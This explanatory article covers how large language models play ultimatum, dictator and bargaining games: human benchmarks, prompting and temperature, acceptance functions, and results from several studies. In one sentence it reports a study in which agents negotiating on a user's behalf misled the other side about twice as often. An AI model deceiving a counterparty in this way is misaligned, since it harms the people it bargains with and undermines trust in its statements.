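# Language Models in Ultimatum, Dictator and Bargaining Games

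## The games, how people play them, and how a language model is made to play

The ultimatum game and the dictator game are short experiments in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger. Economists have used them since the 1980s to measure how much people act out of self-interest and how much out of fairness, and have run them in some thirty countries. Since 2022, researchers have also had large language models play the games. A large language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it answer questions in writing. Some researchers hope that models can stand in for human subjects, who are slower and cost more. Others, including Araujo and Uhlig (2026) in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, expect companies to let models make decisions on their own and want to know beforehand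 how much money those models would give away.

### The rules and the selfish solution

In each game the players divide a pie of 100 points, which stand for money.

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers x of 100 points to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, she gets x and the proposer keeps 100 − x. If she rejects the offer, both get nothing. The game then ends, whereas in a game of alternating offers the responder could make a counter-offer.

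The dictator game removes the responder's choice to accept or reject an offer. The dictator gives the recipient x points, which can be zero, and keeps the rest.

In the Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash, two players each demand a share of 100 points without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for. If they add up to more, each player gets an outside option, the payment for failing to agree, which is usually zero. For example, demands of 50 and 45 are both met, and five points go unclaimed. Demands of 60 and 50 leave both players with nothing if the outside option is zero.

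Suppose two players of the ultimatum game care only about their own money, each knows this about the other, and offers come in whole points. The responder accepts any offer of 1 or more, because refusing would leave her with nothing. The proposer can work this out, so his best positive offer is 1, which leaves him 99. An offer of zero gives the responder nothing whether she accepts or refuses. If she would accept it, he offers 0, and if she would refuse it, he offers 1. So there are two solutions, one point apart, as Falk points out in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*. Economists call this way of reasoning from the last move to the first backward induction. Its result is the self-interested equilibrium, in which the proposer offers almost nothing and the responder accepts any positive offer.

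The responder would do better if she could bind herself in advance to refuse anything under 40, because a proposer who believed her would offer 40. Backward induction rules this threat out. Once an offer of 10 is on the table, refusing it costs her 10 points and wins her nothing. Human responders often refuse all the same, and a proposer who expects that has to think in odds. Write p(x) for the acceptance function, the probability that a responder accepts an offer of x. On average the proposer then earns

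(100 − x) × p(x).

If responders always accept an offer of 40 out of 100, the proposer keeps 60. An offer of 10 would leave him 90, so it earns him more on average only if responders accept it more than two-thirds of the time. A completely selfish proposer might therefore offer 40, so a high offer in the ultimatum game doesn't prove generosity.

A self-interested player in the dictator game gives nothing. Self-interest is much less of a guide in the Nash demand game. If one player demands 70, the other can do no better than demand 30, and the same reasoning works for any two demands that add up to 100, so every such pair is an equilibrium. The players need a shared expectation of which one they will play, and half each is the obvious candidate.

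### How people play

*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) is the usual human benchmark for the ultimatum game. This meta-analysis pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4 per cent of the pie on average, and responders rejected 16.2 per cent of the offers. Average offers varied considerably between studies, from 26 per cent among 21 people in Peru to 51 per cent among 11 people in Japan.

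The most common offer is half the pie, according to the meta-analyses that Araujo and Uhlig cite. The same was true in the first ultimatum experiment, which Werner Güth and colleagues published in 1982. In Falk's summary, 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split and the mean offer was 37 per cent. A week later, when the proposers had some experience, only 2 of 21 offered half, the mean fell to 32 per cent, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

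Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), summarising the literature in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, report that responders often reject offers below 20 per cent of the pie. The overall rejection rate of 16 per cent is easy to misuse, because it is low only when proposers seldom make offers that responders would refuse. If every proposer offered half, responders who turned down everything under 30 per cent would show a rejection rate of zero. Comparing a model with people as responders therefore requires the acceptance function, or at least the acceptance threshold, which is the lowest offer that a responder takes in most trials.

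The usual benchmark for the dictator game is an average gift of 28 per cent of the pie. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, take this figure, as most researchers do, from Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis. Engel also reported that 64 per cent of dictators gave something, which means that those who gave must have given a little over 40 per cent on average. The 28 per cent figure therefore doesn't describe either the people who keep everything or those who share almost equally very well.

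Proposers offer about 40 and dictators give about 28. They face the same choice, except that the responder can refuse a proposer's offer. In 1994 Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games to test the fairness hypothesis, which holds that people make high offers purely because they think them fair. If that were true, removing the responder's veto would change nothing, but offers were clearly higher in the ultimatum game. Economists therefore attribute what dictators give to fairness or altruism, and treat the extra that proposers offer as insurance against rejection.

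Later evidence mostly supports this. *Social preferences across different populations* (Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2021) combines 96 ultimatum results and 144 dictator results. Its conference draft estimates that, after a correction for selective publication, proposers offer 42.6 per cent on average and dictators give 30.6 per cent. The raw average for the same dictator results is 25.3 per cent, so the familiar figure of 28 per cent is probably accurate to within about three points. The draft calls the difference between the games a "strategic gift", and its size depends on where the experiment takes place. For the least developed country in the data, the draft estimates offers of 42.5 per cent and dictators' gifts of 36.5 per cent, a gap that is not statistically significant. For the most developed country, the estimates are 38.3 and 20.6 per cent, and the gap is wider mostly because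 dictators give less. Fear of rejection therefore explains the gap well in the rich countries where most of the experiments took place, but there is little gap to explain elsewhere.

Polachek and colleagues turn the same comparison into a test for language models: does a model offer more when the other player can refuse? The test works well in one direction. A model that gives a dictator's recipient more than it offers a responder can hardly be weighing the risk of refusal. But a model that offers half in both games might be fair, or it might have missed the difference between them, and the two averages alone cannot separate these cases. (Economists also have a formula that puts one weight on envy and another on guilt, and some have fitted it to models.)

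### How a language model plays

To have a language model play, a researcher writes a prompt that gives the rules, the model's role and the size of the pie, and the model replies in text. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), for example, the researchers tell the model that it is the proposer, that there are 100 dollars to divide, and that both players earn nothing if the responder rejects. They ask for one concrete amount in square brackets so that a program can extract it from the reply. Araujo and Uhlig ask for a short rationale, then the amount to keep and the amount to hand over, and they discard any reply in which the two amounts do not add up to the pie. The prompt must also specify on whose behalf the model plays. In some of Araujo and Uhlig's prompts, the model is told that the money is its own, and in others a user asks it for advice on how to divide the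 user's money.

When a language model plays, usually no real money changes hands. The prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) assures the model that the tokens in the game "have real monetary value", but the model has nothing to spend them on. Oosterbeek and colleagues left out every study with hypothetical stakes. *Social preferences across different populations* also excludes those studies, along with any that had computerised players or called the recipient a "partner", a word that can make dictators more generous. These rules would exclude the usual experiments with models from the meta-analyses that supply their human benchmarks. The comparison still has some value, but a gap of a few points between a model and the benchmark could come from the missing money alone.

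How a language model plays depends on its training. A base model has learned only to predict text, so if a researcher gives it the beginning of a report about an experiment, it continues the way such reports tend to go. Developers then put most models through post-training, which turns the text predictor into a helpful assistant. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. "Instruct" in a model's name usually means that it has been post-trained. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that post-training pushes some models into giving away more than they should.

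A researcher can also assign the model a character with a persona prompt. Zhang and colleagues give their model a dictator game with 100 units in two versions that are identical except that one describes the decision-maker as generous and the other as selfish. A third version, with no persona, is the baseline. A persona can also be as little as a title and surname. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, describe an offer from a Mr. Wagner to a Ms. Huang and have the model finish a sentence about what Ms. Huang decided. The model is then predicting what another person would do, whereas a prompt that begins with "you" is a question about what the model itself would do, so it can answer the two differently without contradicting itself.

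The same prompt does not always produce the same answer. A model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and for each step it computes a score for every token it might write next. The program then draws one at random. If z is the score of a token, the program draws that token with a probability proportional to

exp(z / T),

where T is the temperature, a number that the researcher sets. At a temperature of 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour whatever was already likely, and near zero the program picks the likeliest token every time. Take a model that, at temperature 1, accepts an offer with probability 80 per cent and rejects it with 20. At 0.7 the same model accepts in about 88 per cent of trials, and at 0.3 in about 99. Aher and colleagues sampled at 1. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against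 human behavioural distributions*, used 0.7. Polachek and colleagues left each of their ten models at its default setting, which need not be the same for all of them. Acceptance rates from these studies are therefore not on one scale, even before anyone asks whether the models differ.

Language models raise another difficulty that experiments with students do not. The ultimatum game is famous, and the models' training data almost certainly include descriptions of it, as Aher and colleagues concede. A model that offers 40 might be making a decision or only repeating a number from that data. Araujo and Uhlig examined the reasons their models gave and found little sign of copying from the experimental literature. That is weak reassurance, because a model can reproduce a familiar number without mentioning its source. A harder test is to change the payoffs so that the well-known answer is no longer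 the profitable one.

### Three ways to measure a responder

A proposer chooses a single number, while a responder's behaviour is a function that gives the probability of accepting each possible offer. Researchers measure this function in three ways.

The simplest way to test a model as the responder is to give it one offer and ask whether it accepts. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* states the offer out of 100 tokens, spells out what each player receives after either answer, and has the model choose "Accept" or "Reject" from a list. Each question covers only one offer, so it takes a series to show how the model's answers change with the offer. Bin Tareaf gave each model nine offers between 10 and 50 points and ran twenty games for each offer. The fixed series matters because games between copies of a model don't show how it would respond to an offer of 20 if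 the copies all offer half.

The researcher can instead ask for the minimum. The responder prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* asks for the lowest amount out of 100 dollars that the model would accept, so one reply covers every possible offer. Economists do this with people too and call it the strategy method, in which the responder either answers every possible offer in turn or names a cut-off. Oosterbeek and colleagues note that naming a cut-off forces the responder to be consistent. She can't say that she would take 30 but refuse 35, though a model that answers offer by offer may do that. They also found that responders playing for money accept offers less often under the strategy method than when they face a real offer.

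Aher and colleagues skip the sampling and read the model's probabilities directly. Their prompt stops just before the decision, at the words "decides to", and they look up how likely the model is to continue with "accept" and how likely with "reject". The acceptance probability is

P(accept) / (P(accept) + P(reject)).

They call the sum in the denominator the validity rate. If "accept" has a probability of 0.60, "reject" has 0.15, and other words have the remaining 0.25, the validity rate is 0.75 and the acceptance probability is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. If we sampled repeatedly at temperature 1 and discarded replies that were neither word, the share of acceptances would approach this value as the number of samples grew. The single calculation replaces thousands of trials and reveals differences too small to show up in a hundred samples.

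When the three methods disagree, temperature is the first thing to check. The model in the earlier example has an acceptance probability of 80 per cent by direct reading, but a researcher who samples it at a temperature of 0.7 will report about 88 per cent, and both figures are correct.

A stated minimum can differ from the yes-or-no answers for a different reason. A model might name 30 as its minimum and then accept an actual offer of 20. The question about a minimum calls for a number, and the literature in the model's training data is full of numbers between 20 and 30. The question about a single offer presents a choice between 20 points and nothing. To compare the two methods, researchers can collect stated minimums from many samples and compare the share that are 20 or lower with the acceptance rate for an offer of 20. If the two rates are far apart, "the model's threshold" is meaningful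 only when the question that produced it is specified.

Direct reading measures the model's choice at the end of the prompt, before it has written any reasoning, and reasoning can change that choice. Bin Tareaf tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose round after round whether to cooperate. When he told the model Qwen3-8B to think step by step before answering, its cooperation rate dropped by 99 percentage points. Yes-or-no questions can also be sensitive to the order of the options. In the same game, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 points. A responder's choice may be steadier than choices in this game, but these results are a good reason to vary the order of "accept" and "reject" before trusting a rate.

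### A hundred samples and a hundred people

Researchers usually give a model the same prompt many times, with no memory of earlier runs. Polachek and colleagues queried each model 150 times per condition. The resulting tables look like tables of human data, with a mean, a spread and a number of observations, but the observations are repeated responses from one model rather than choices by different people.

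Suppose a model accepts an offer of 20 in 60 of 100 samples. Each sample is a new draw from the same probabilities, so the seventeenth draw at an offer of 20 has no connection with the seventeenth draw at an offer of 10. Among 100 people, the same count would mean that about sixty were willing to take 20 and forty were not, and most of those forty would also refuse 10. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, the baseline group consists of forty "agents". The code gives them names from Agent_1 to Agent_40 and matching subject numbers, but no instructions. It loops through the ages from 20 to 59 to create them but never passes an age to the model.

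More samples make an estimate more precise. An acceptance rate of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 draws and about half a point with 10,000. But the estimate still applies only to one model with one wording at one temperature. Often the replies hardly vary. Araujo and Uhlig, for example, cut their repetitions for each set-up from 100 to 50 because the replies barely changed. Human proposers do vary, so a model that offered exactly 40 every time would match the human average without resembling any human group on record.

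Researchers can add variety by changing the prompt from one trial to the next. Aher and colleagues drew on 1,000 combinations of title and surname, so each simulated responder had a slightly different prompt and could have slightly different odds of accepting an offer. Researchers have to check against human data whether the simulated responders differ from one another as people do.

Results differ much more between models than between runs of the same model. In Bin Tareaf's tests of twelve models, the average ultimatum offer ranged from 20 to 60 per cent of the pie, while most models hardly varied from run to run. For a claim about language models in general, that study therefore has a sample size of twelve, however many times each model was run.

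## Acceptance rates offer by offer: the 2022 simulated responders

In 2022, Aher and colleagues produced one of the earliest acceptance functions from language models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, all five models they used were due to be retired on 4 January 2024, so the measured rates are now historical. But an acceptance function can also be used to calculate whether a proposer earns more by making low offers, and this works for any responder, human or model.

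### Eleven offers and ten thousand pairs of names

The pie was 10 dollars, and the offers were every whole-dollar amount from 0 to 10. For the players' names, Aher and colleagues took 500 surnames from US census data, a hundred from each of five racial groups, and paired each surname with five others, one from each group. Every pair appeared with all four combinations of "Mr." and "Ms.", which gave 10,000 pairings of a proposer with a responder. With eleven offers per pairing, each model received 110,000 prompts. The researchers read the acceptance probability for each prompt directly.

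To avoid tuning the prompt towards the results they hoped for, Aher and colleagues revised its wording only to raise the validity rate, which is the total probability the model gives to "accept" and "reject". They looked at acceptance rates afterwards. With the final wording, the validity rate was 88 per cent for the cheapest model and 99.5 per cent for the most expensive.

### One rising curve and four flat ones

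The conference version of the paper, *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, lists the five models in order of price: text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Text-ada-001 and text-babbage-001 accepted nearly every offer. Text-curie-001 rejected nearly every offer, even though it put 99.4 per cent of its probability on the two permitted words, so a high validity rate does not show that a model has followed the game. Text-davinci-001 accepted an offer of nothing about 60 per cent of the time and always accepted the whole pie, but its acceptance rate changed little between those extremes.

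Of the five models, only text-davinci-002 had an acceptance rate that rose with the offer as people's does. It rarely accepted 0 or 1 dollar and almost always accepted 5 or more. Aher and colleagues conclude that larger models simulate people more faithfully, but one success is weak evidence for a trend with size, and the models may also have differed in their training.

The curve matches people best at its two ends. Aher and colleagues treat it as a robust finding that human responders almost always accept half or more and rarely accept a tenth or less. Human groups differ widely between these points, and sometimes at them. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, part of an open economics textbook, reports an experiment by Joseph Henrich and colleagues with students in the United States and farmers in Kenya. An offer of 20 per cent of the pie was acceptable to 65 per cent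 of the students and 10 per cent of the farmers. Even at 10 per cent of the pie, 60 per cent of the students would accept, contrary to the supposedly robust pattern. Responders in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of more than half, which text-davinci-002 almost always accepted. A curve that fits the general human pattern can therefore differ greatly from the behaviour of the particular group a researcher wants to study.

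Aher and colleagues wrote new material for the other three experiments in their paper, including trivia questions and a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in case the models had memorised the originals. They did not do this for the ultimatum game, but other researchers have since tested for memorised thresholds by changing the payoffs for rejecting an offer.

### Names, and men facing women

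The simulated responders differed by name, consistently across similar offers. A pair of names that raised the odds of acceptance at 2 dollars also raised them at 1, 3 and 4 dollars. Correlations were above 0.9 among these offers, and also among offers of 6 to 9 dollars. Real people are consistent in this way too. The experiment had no data on actual women called Huang, so the correlations don't show whether the model's Ms. Huang behaves like them.

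The players' titles strongly affected acceptance. At an offer of 2 dollars, text-davinci-002 gave men facing a woman an average acceptance rate of about 60 per cent, and women facing a man about 20 per cent. Pairs with the same title had similar acceptance rates. Aher and colleagues note that the result fits the "chivalry hypothesis", by which men accept worse offers from women, but that the evidence on gender differences from human experiments is inconsistent. A gap this large is at least as likely to be a stereotype that the model picked up from its training text. Removing it would have a drawback for simulation because, as Aher and colleagues also note, a model that shows no gender differences can't reproduce the ones that exist.

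A later paper, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025), found almost no gender gap. It had Google's Gemma-7B play the game with pies of 2 to 10, as a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly. The acceptance threshold was 1.52 for male responders and 1.46 for female ones. But Gemma-7B accepted nearly any positive offer, which left little room for a gap. A model that rejected more low offers might have shown a larger one.

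Names also give very little information about a person. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) reports that personas built from individual people's behaviour in economic experiments brought simulated play closer to human play, mostly for responders.

### GPT-4 as a man called Jerry

Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) put much the same question to GPT-4 (version 0613) in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*. John receives 10 dollars and offers Jerry some of it, and the model has to finish a sentence that begins "Jerry decides to". The researchers told the model to impersonate "a human called Jerry" in one condition and a Jerry "who cares a lot about fairness" in the other. They collected ten answers for each offer.

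The merely human Jerry rejected 0 and 1 dollar every time, and accepted 2 dollars in two answers of ten and 3 dollars in nine. In the researchers' summary, he accepted everything from 4 dollars up, though the raw answers include one rejection at 4 dollars. Nearly the whole rise in acceptance falls between 2 and 3 dollars. Some of this steepness comes from the temperature, which Coletta and colleagues set at 0.5. If the choice depends on a single word, the odds of accepting at that setting are the square of what they would be at 1. The 90 per cent acceptance of 3 dollars would then correspond to 75 per cent at a temperature of 1, and the 20 per cent for 2 dollars to 33 per cent. These figures are rough because there are only ten answers per offer, but the rise would still be steep.

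The fair Jerry rejected every offer from 0 to 4 dollars, so his acceptance rate was flat below an even split. He accepted the even split in only four answers of ten, rejected every offer from 6 to 9 dollars, and accepted all 10 dollars every time. A strict dislike of inequality, like that of the responders in Papua New Guinea, could explain why he refused more than half, but not why he accepted all 10 dollars, which also surprised Coletta and colleagues. The persona prompt made the model refuse more often without giving it a coherent idea of a fair split.

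### When a greedy offer pays

Written in shares of the pie instead of points, with s for the offer and A(s) for the acceptance function, the proposer's expected earnings are

(1 − s) × A(s).

An even split that responders always accept is worth 0.5. A smaller offer is worth more than that only if

A(s) > 0.5 / (1 − s).

At s = 0.2 the right-hand side is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so a proposer who offers a fifth of the pie earns more than half of it on average if responders accept more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

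In the 2022 simulation, men facing a woman accepted 2 dollars of 10 about 60 per cent of the time. The proposer can therefore expect 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the pie, slightly less than an even split would bring. Women facing a man accepted the same offer 20 per cent of the time, which leaves the proposer an expected 0.16. Later models that accept 1 point of 100 leave the proposer 0.99. Text-davinci-001 was also easy to exploit, since a proposer who offered it nothing would expect to earn about 0.60.

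The margin for the 60 per cent responder is small enough that temperature can reverse it. A model that accepts an offer with probability 0.60 at a temperature of 1 accepts it with probability 0.64 at 0.7. The proposer's expected share is then 0.51, so the low offer earns more than an even split.

The table applies the calculation to the two human groups in the textbook and to GPT-4 as the ordinary Jerry. Each cell gives the acceptance rate, followed by what the proposer expects to keep out of 100 points.

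| Offer | Rate above which it beats an even split | US students | Kenyan farmers | GPT-4 as "a human called Jerry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 60%, keeps 54 | 0%, keeps 0 | 0%, keeps 0 |
| 20 | 62.5% | 65%, keeps 52 | 10%, keeps 8 | 20%, keeps 16 |
| 30 | 71% | 85%, keeps 60 | 52%, keeps 36 | 90%, keeps 63 |
| 40 | 83% | 90%, keeps 54 | 96%, keeps 58 | 100%, keeps 60 |
| 50 | | 100%, keeps 50 | 100%, keeps 50 | 100%, keeps 50 |

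The students rejected four in ten of the smallest offers, but these offers still earned proposers 54 on average, more than the 50 from an even split. The offer that earned proposers the most was 30 with the students and 40 with the farmers, and in each group it was also the most common offer. As CORE Econ notes, that fits proposers who maximise their own earnings. Against GPT-4's Jerry, the best offer is 30. Jerry rejects 20 often enough to make it a worse offer than 30, but accepts 30 often enough that a selfish proposer would not offer an even split.

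Coletta and colleagues tested such incentives directly. They trained a small neural network to imitate GPT-4's answers as the responder, and had a simple learning program play the proposer and learn by trial and error which offers earned the most. The program settled on roughly equal splits against the fair Jerry, as the calculation predicts, but on offering 2 dollars against the ordinary Jerry. That is odd, because with GPT-4's own answers an offer of 2 dollars would earn the proposer 1.60 on average, and an offer of 3 dollars would earn 6.30. Either the imitating network accepted 2 dollars far more often than GPT-4 had, or the program stopped searching too soon.

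### A graded rejection rate and a fixed threshold

If a selfish proposer knows the fixed minimum a responder will accept, he offers exactly that much. A responder with a minimum of 30 out of 100 therefore gets 30, and one with a minimum of 50 gets half. But if a proposer offers 40 because he sincerely believes it is fair, perhaps because he earned the money, a responder with a minimum of 50 rejects the offer and both get nothing.

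A graded rejection rate avoids this trade-off. The responder accepts a low offer of share s with a probability just under 0.5/(1 − s), so the proposer expects slightly less than half the pie and gains nothing by being greedy. The forum post *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives the rule for a pie of 10: accept a split of 7 to 3 with a probability a little below 5/7. The proposer's expected share should fall slightly as his offers get greedier, so that the fair offer is always his best one. Most deals with the sincere proposer still go through. If he offers 40 out of 100, she accepts about 83 per cent of the time, and on average he gets about 50 and she gets about 33.

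The rule comes from a more general principle in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which considers two players who disagree about what is fair. If one gives in, everyone has a reason to adopt a self-serving idea of fairness, and if both insist, they lose the whole gain from cooperating. Yudkowsky proposed accepting an unfair bargain only when the other side also gets less than the fair bargain would have given it. Suppose the fair result is 12 each and no deal leaves both with 8. Accepting 11 when the other player gets 13 rewards the unfair demand, but accepting 10 when the other gets 11 doesn't, and it still leaves both better off than no deal. In the ultimatum game nobody can reduce the total being split, but occasionally rejecting unfair offers at random has the same effect because it lowers what the proposer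 gets on average.

Some human responders come close to the rule. *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, lists acceptance rates from one study of 96 per cent for 5 dollars of 10, 79 per cent for 4, 45 per cent for 3 and 27 per cent for 2. A proposer facing these responders expects to earn 4.80 dollars if he offers 5, 4.74 if he offers 4, 3.15 if he offers 3 and 2.16 if he offers 2. Offering 4 instead of 5 costs him 6 cents on average, while offering 2 costs him more than half of his expected earnings. Acceptance rates that rise gradually don't always make low offers unprofitable. The US students' rates also rise gradually, but they are above the break-even rate for offers from 10 to 40, so a proposer expects to earn more from any of those offers than from an even split.

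People disagree about whether random rejection is a threat. A commenter in the forum discussion *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers* argues that it is, and that threats can be good. *Probabilistic Negotiation* treats the rule as milder than retaliation, because the responder takes away only what the proposer would gain by being unfair, and the low offer may have been an honest mistake. If random rejection is a threat, a proposer who believes in never giving in to threats should ignore it and make his low offer anyway. Either way, a purely selfish responder wouldn't carry out the rejections once she had the offer in front of her.

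The weights, prompt and temperature fix a language model's odds of accepting each offer before any offer arrives. A proposer with access to the same model can measure those odds by presenting each offer a thousand times. If the model has a fixed threshold, the proposer will find the lowest offer it accepts and make that offer. If the model follows the graded rule, no offer gives the proposer a higher expected payoff than an even split.

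That protection depends on the temperature, however. At a temperature of 1, a model that followed the rule exactly would accept an offer of 20 a little less than 62.5 per cent of the time, which is low enough to deter a selfish proposer from making it. Near zero, the model would always pick the more likely word, which under the rule is "accept" for almost every positive offer, so a selfish proposer could keep almost the whole pie.

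## Six models asked for an offer and a minimum share, 2026

The 2022 experiment used its models only as responders. Araujo and Uhlig asked six newer models to propose a split in some prompts and to name the lowest share they would accept in others. The prompts also varied the amount to be split and whether each player was a person or an AI.

### Sixteen settings for each role

Five of the models ran on an ordinary notebook computer: Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger reasoning model R1. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training sets. The sixth was GPT-5 mini, whose size OpenAI does not publish.

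When the model plays for itself, the prompt gives it 10 dollars to distribute between itself and either a person or another AI model. The prompt includes the usual rules, and the model then has to propose an amount and explain why. When the model advises, a user with 10 dollars asks for help with "an economic problem": how much to propose to a person or an AI model. The reply has to give the two amounts under the labels "keep" and "distribute".

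The responder prompts follow the same pattern and ask for the lowest share that the model would accept, or that the user should accept. The pies are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars, which gives each role sixteen settings, each repeated 50 to 100 times.

The table gives the results as percentages of the pie. The third column comes from a straight line fitted to the offers, and the next two give the change in the offer, in percentage points, when a person replaces an AI.

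| Model | Mean offer | Offer from a pie of 10 dollars, and of 10,000 | Change when the responder is a person | Change when the model advises a person | Mean minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 7, 8 | +7 | −10 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 15, 32 | −24 | −1 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 33.1 | 41, 25 | +27 | −13 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 57, 29 | −2 | −72 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 70, 54 | +7 | +1 | 46.7 |
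| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 83, 44 | +13 | −5 | 36.3 |

GPT-5 mini came closest to the self-interested equilibrium in both roles. Mistral 7B and the 3B Llama offered the most and demanded the most. The 70B Llama's average offer of 44.1 per cent was the nearest to the human average of about 40 per cent, but its individual offers were close to either everything or nothing.

### The large Llama, for itself and for a user

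Araujo and Uhlig estimate that the 70B Llama offers another AI 91.6 per cent of a 10-dollar pie when it plays for itself and 20 per cent when it advises a person. They assume that advising changes the offer by the same amount regardless of the responder or the size of the pie. Without that assumption, the 20 per cent estimate falls to about 7 per cent with an AI responder and about 1 per cent with a human one.

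The 70B Llama gave almost the same answer every time it saw the same prompt, so its offers can be worked out from the published coefficients. For its advice on facing an AI, the fitted line starts at 7.41 per cent for a 10-dollar pie and drops 3.09 points with each tenfold increase. Recommending an offer of one dollar, whatever the pie, would produce both numbers to the second decimal. For its own play against another AI, the line fits offers of 9 dollars out of 10, all of 100 and all of 1,000, with no usable replies for the largest pie. For its play against a person, the coefficients fit the same three offers and an offer of zero out of 10,000. Araujo and Uhlig don't print these offers, but the match is too close to be chance.

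The obvious explanation for the gap is that an assistant looks after its user's money and has no use for money of its own, but the wording of the prompts could also contribute in two ways. Only the advice prompts contain the phrase "economic problem", which could easily prompt the textbook solution. Also, a model told that it has 100 dollars "to distribute" might take the label "distribute" to mean the whole sum to be divided, and so enter 100 there and 0 under "keep". Another run with the phrase moved to the other prompts and the labels changed would show how much of the 72-point gap is due to wording.

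Other models changed less. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek offered 10 and 13 points less when they advised a person, while Gemma and Mistral barely changed on average. The 3B Llama's offers dropped slightly on average, but its advice was 11 points more generous than its own play when the responder was an AI and 20 points less generous when the responder was a person.

Users seem to affect bargaining more when they take part than when the prompt only describes them. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, had pairs of agents negotiate for users in seven games, with eight models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Their version of the ultimatum game allows counter-offers. In that game, an agent that could consult its user, played by another model, earned 25.9 per cent more for its side than one that had only a written description of the user's preferences.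 The gain ranged from 17 to 33 per cent across the eight models. Over the seven games the average gain was 13.7 per cent, and it vanished when the user answered only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain therefore seems to come from what the user says, with little added by acting for someone. Agents with a user also misled the other side about twice as often, even when the user sent only stock phrases.

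### Larger pies

The size of the pie should not affect the share offered by a selfish proposer, who offers next to nothing, or by one who believes in equal shares, who offers half. Four of the six models offered a smaller share as the pie grew. With each tenfold increase, the offer fell by 13 points for the 3B Llama, 9 for the 70B Llama, and a little over 5 for Mistral and DeepSeek. GPT-5 mini's offers did not change, and Gemma's rose by nearly 6 points. In the University of Chicago's research brief on Araujo and Uhlig's paper, David Fettig states as a general rule that models keep more when the amounts are larger, but this is true of only four of the six.

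Some of the decline occurs because the 70B Llama advised offering AI responders one dollar whatever the size of the pie, which is 10 per cent of the smallest pie and 0.01 per cent of the largest. Gemma's average includes two opposite trends. Playing for itself against another AI, Gemma cut its offer by 15 points with each tenfold increase in the pie. Advising a person who faced an AI, it raised the offer by 29 points each time, from about nothing to more than 80 per cent of the largest pie, or over 8,000 dollars, which is hard to explain by any theory of stakes.

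Pie size alone accounts for 37 per cent of the variation in the 3B Llama's offers and less than 10 per cent in every other model's. When the researchers let the effects of pie size and player type depend on each other, their equation accounts for 84 to 94 per cent of the variation in four of the models, but only 29 per cent in GPT-5 mini and 14 per cent in Mistral. They therefore call the behaviour varied but predictable. It is predictable in a narrow sense, since a model that answers each prompt the same way every time will fit such an equation well. The equation may not predict the answer to a reworded prompt. Polachek and colleagues also tested how sensitive language models are to the stakes in both the dictator and ultimatum games.

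### A person or a machine on the other side

DeepSeek, Mistral, the 3B Llama and GPT-5 mini offered more to people than to AIs. This makes sense for a proposer that cares only about money if it expects people to refuse low offers and AIs to accept them. Gemma offered people 24 points less than AIs. The 70B Llama's offers to people and AIs did not differ significantly.

*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. All five offered 4 to 25 points more when the responder was a person. They also demanded 11 to 26 points more when answering for a person than when answering for themselves.

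People make a similar distinction in some experiments. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players who faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI made smaller opening offers to the AI. Human proposers offered 3.3 points on average to the human and 2.4 to the AI. AI proposers offered 3.2 and 2.6, a gap about two-thirds as large. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. Araujo and Uhlig's prompts about an AI opponent do not mention anyone who would receive its share, so a model may have treated money offered to the AI as benefiting nobody.

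### Giving away more than half

Araujo and Uhlig sort the replies into three patterns. In "Spock mode", named after the logical character in *Star Trek*, a model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts very little as responder. In "human mode", it offers about half and rejects low offers. In "altruistic mode", which they had not expected, it offers well above half. A model can switch patterns, as the 70B Llama does when it goes from nearly the whole pie to one dollar.

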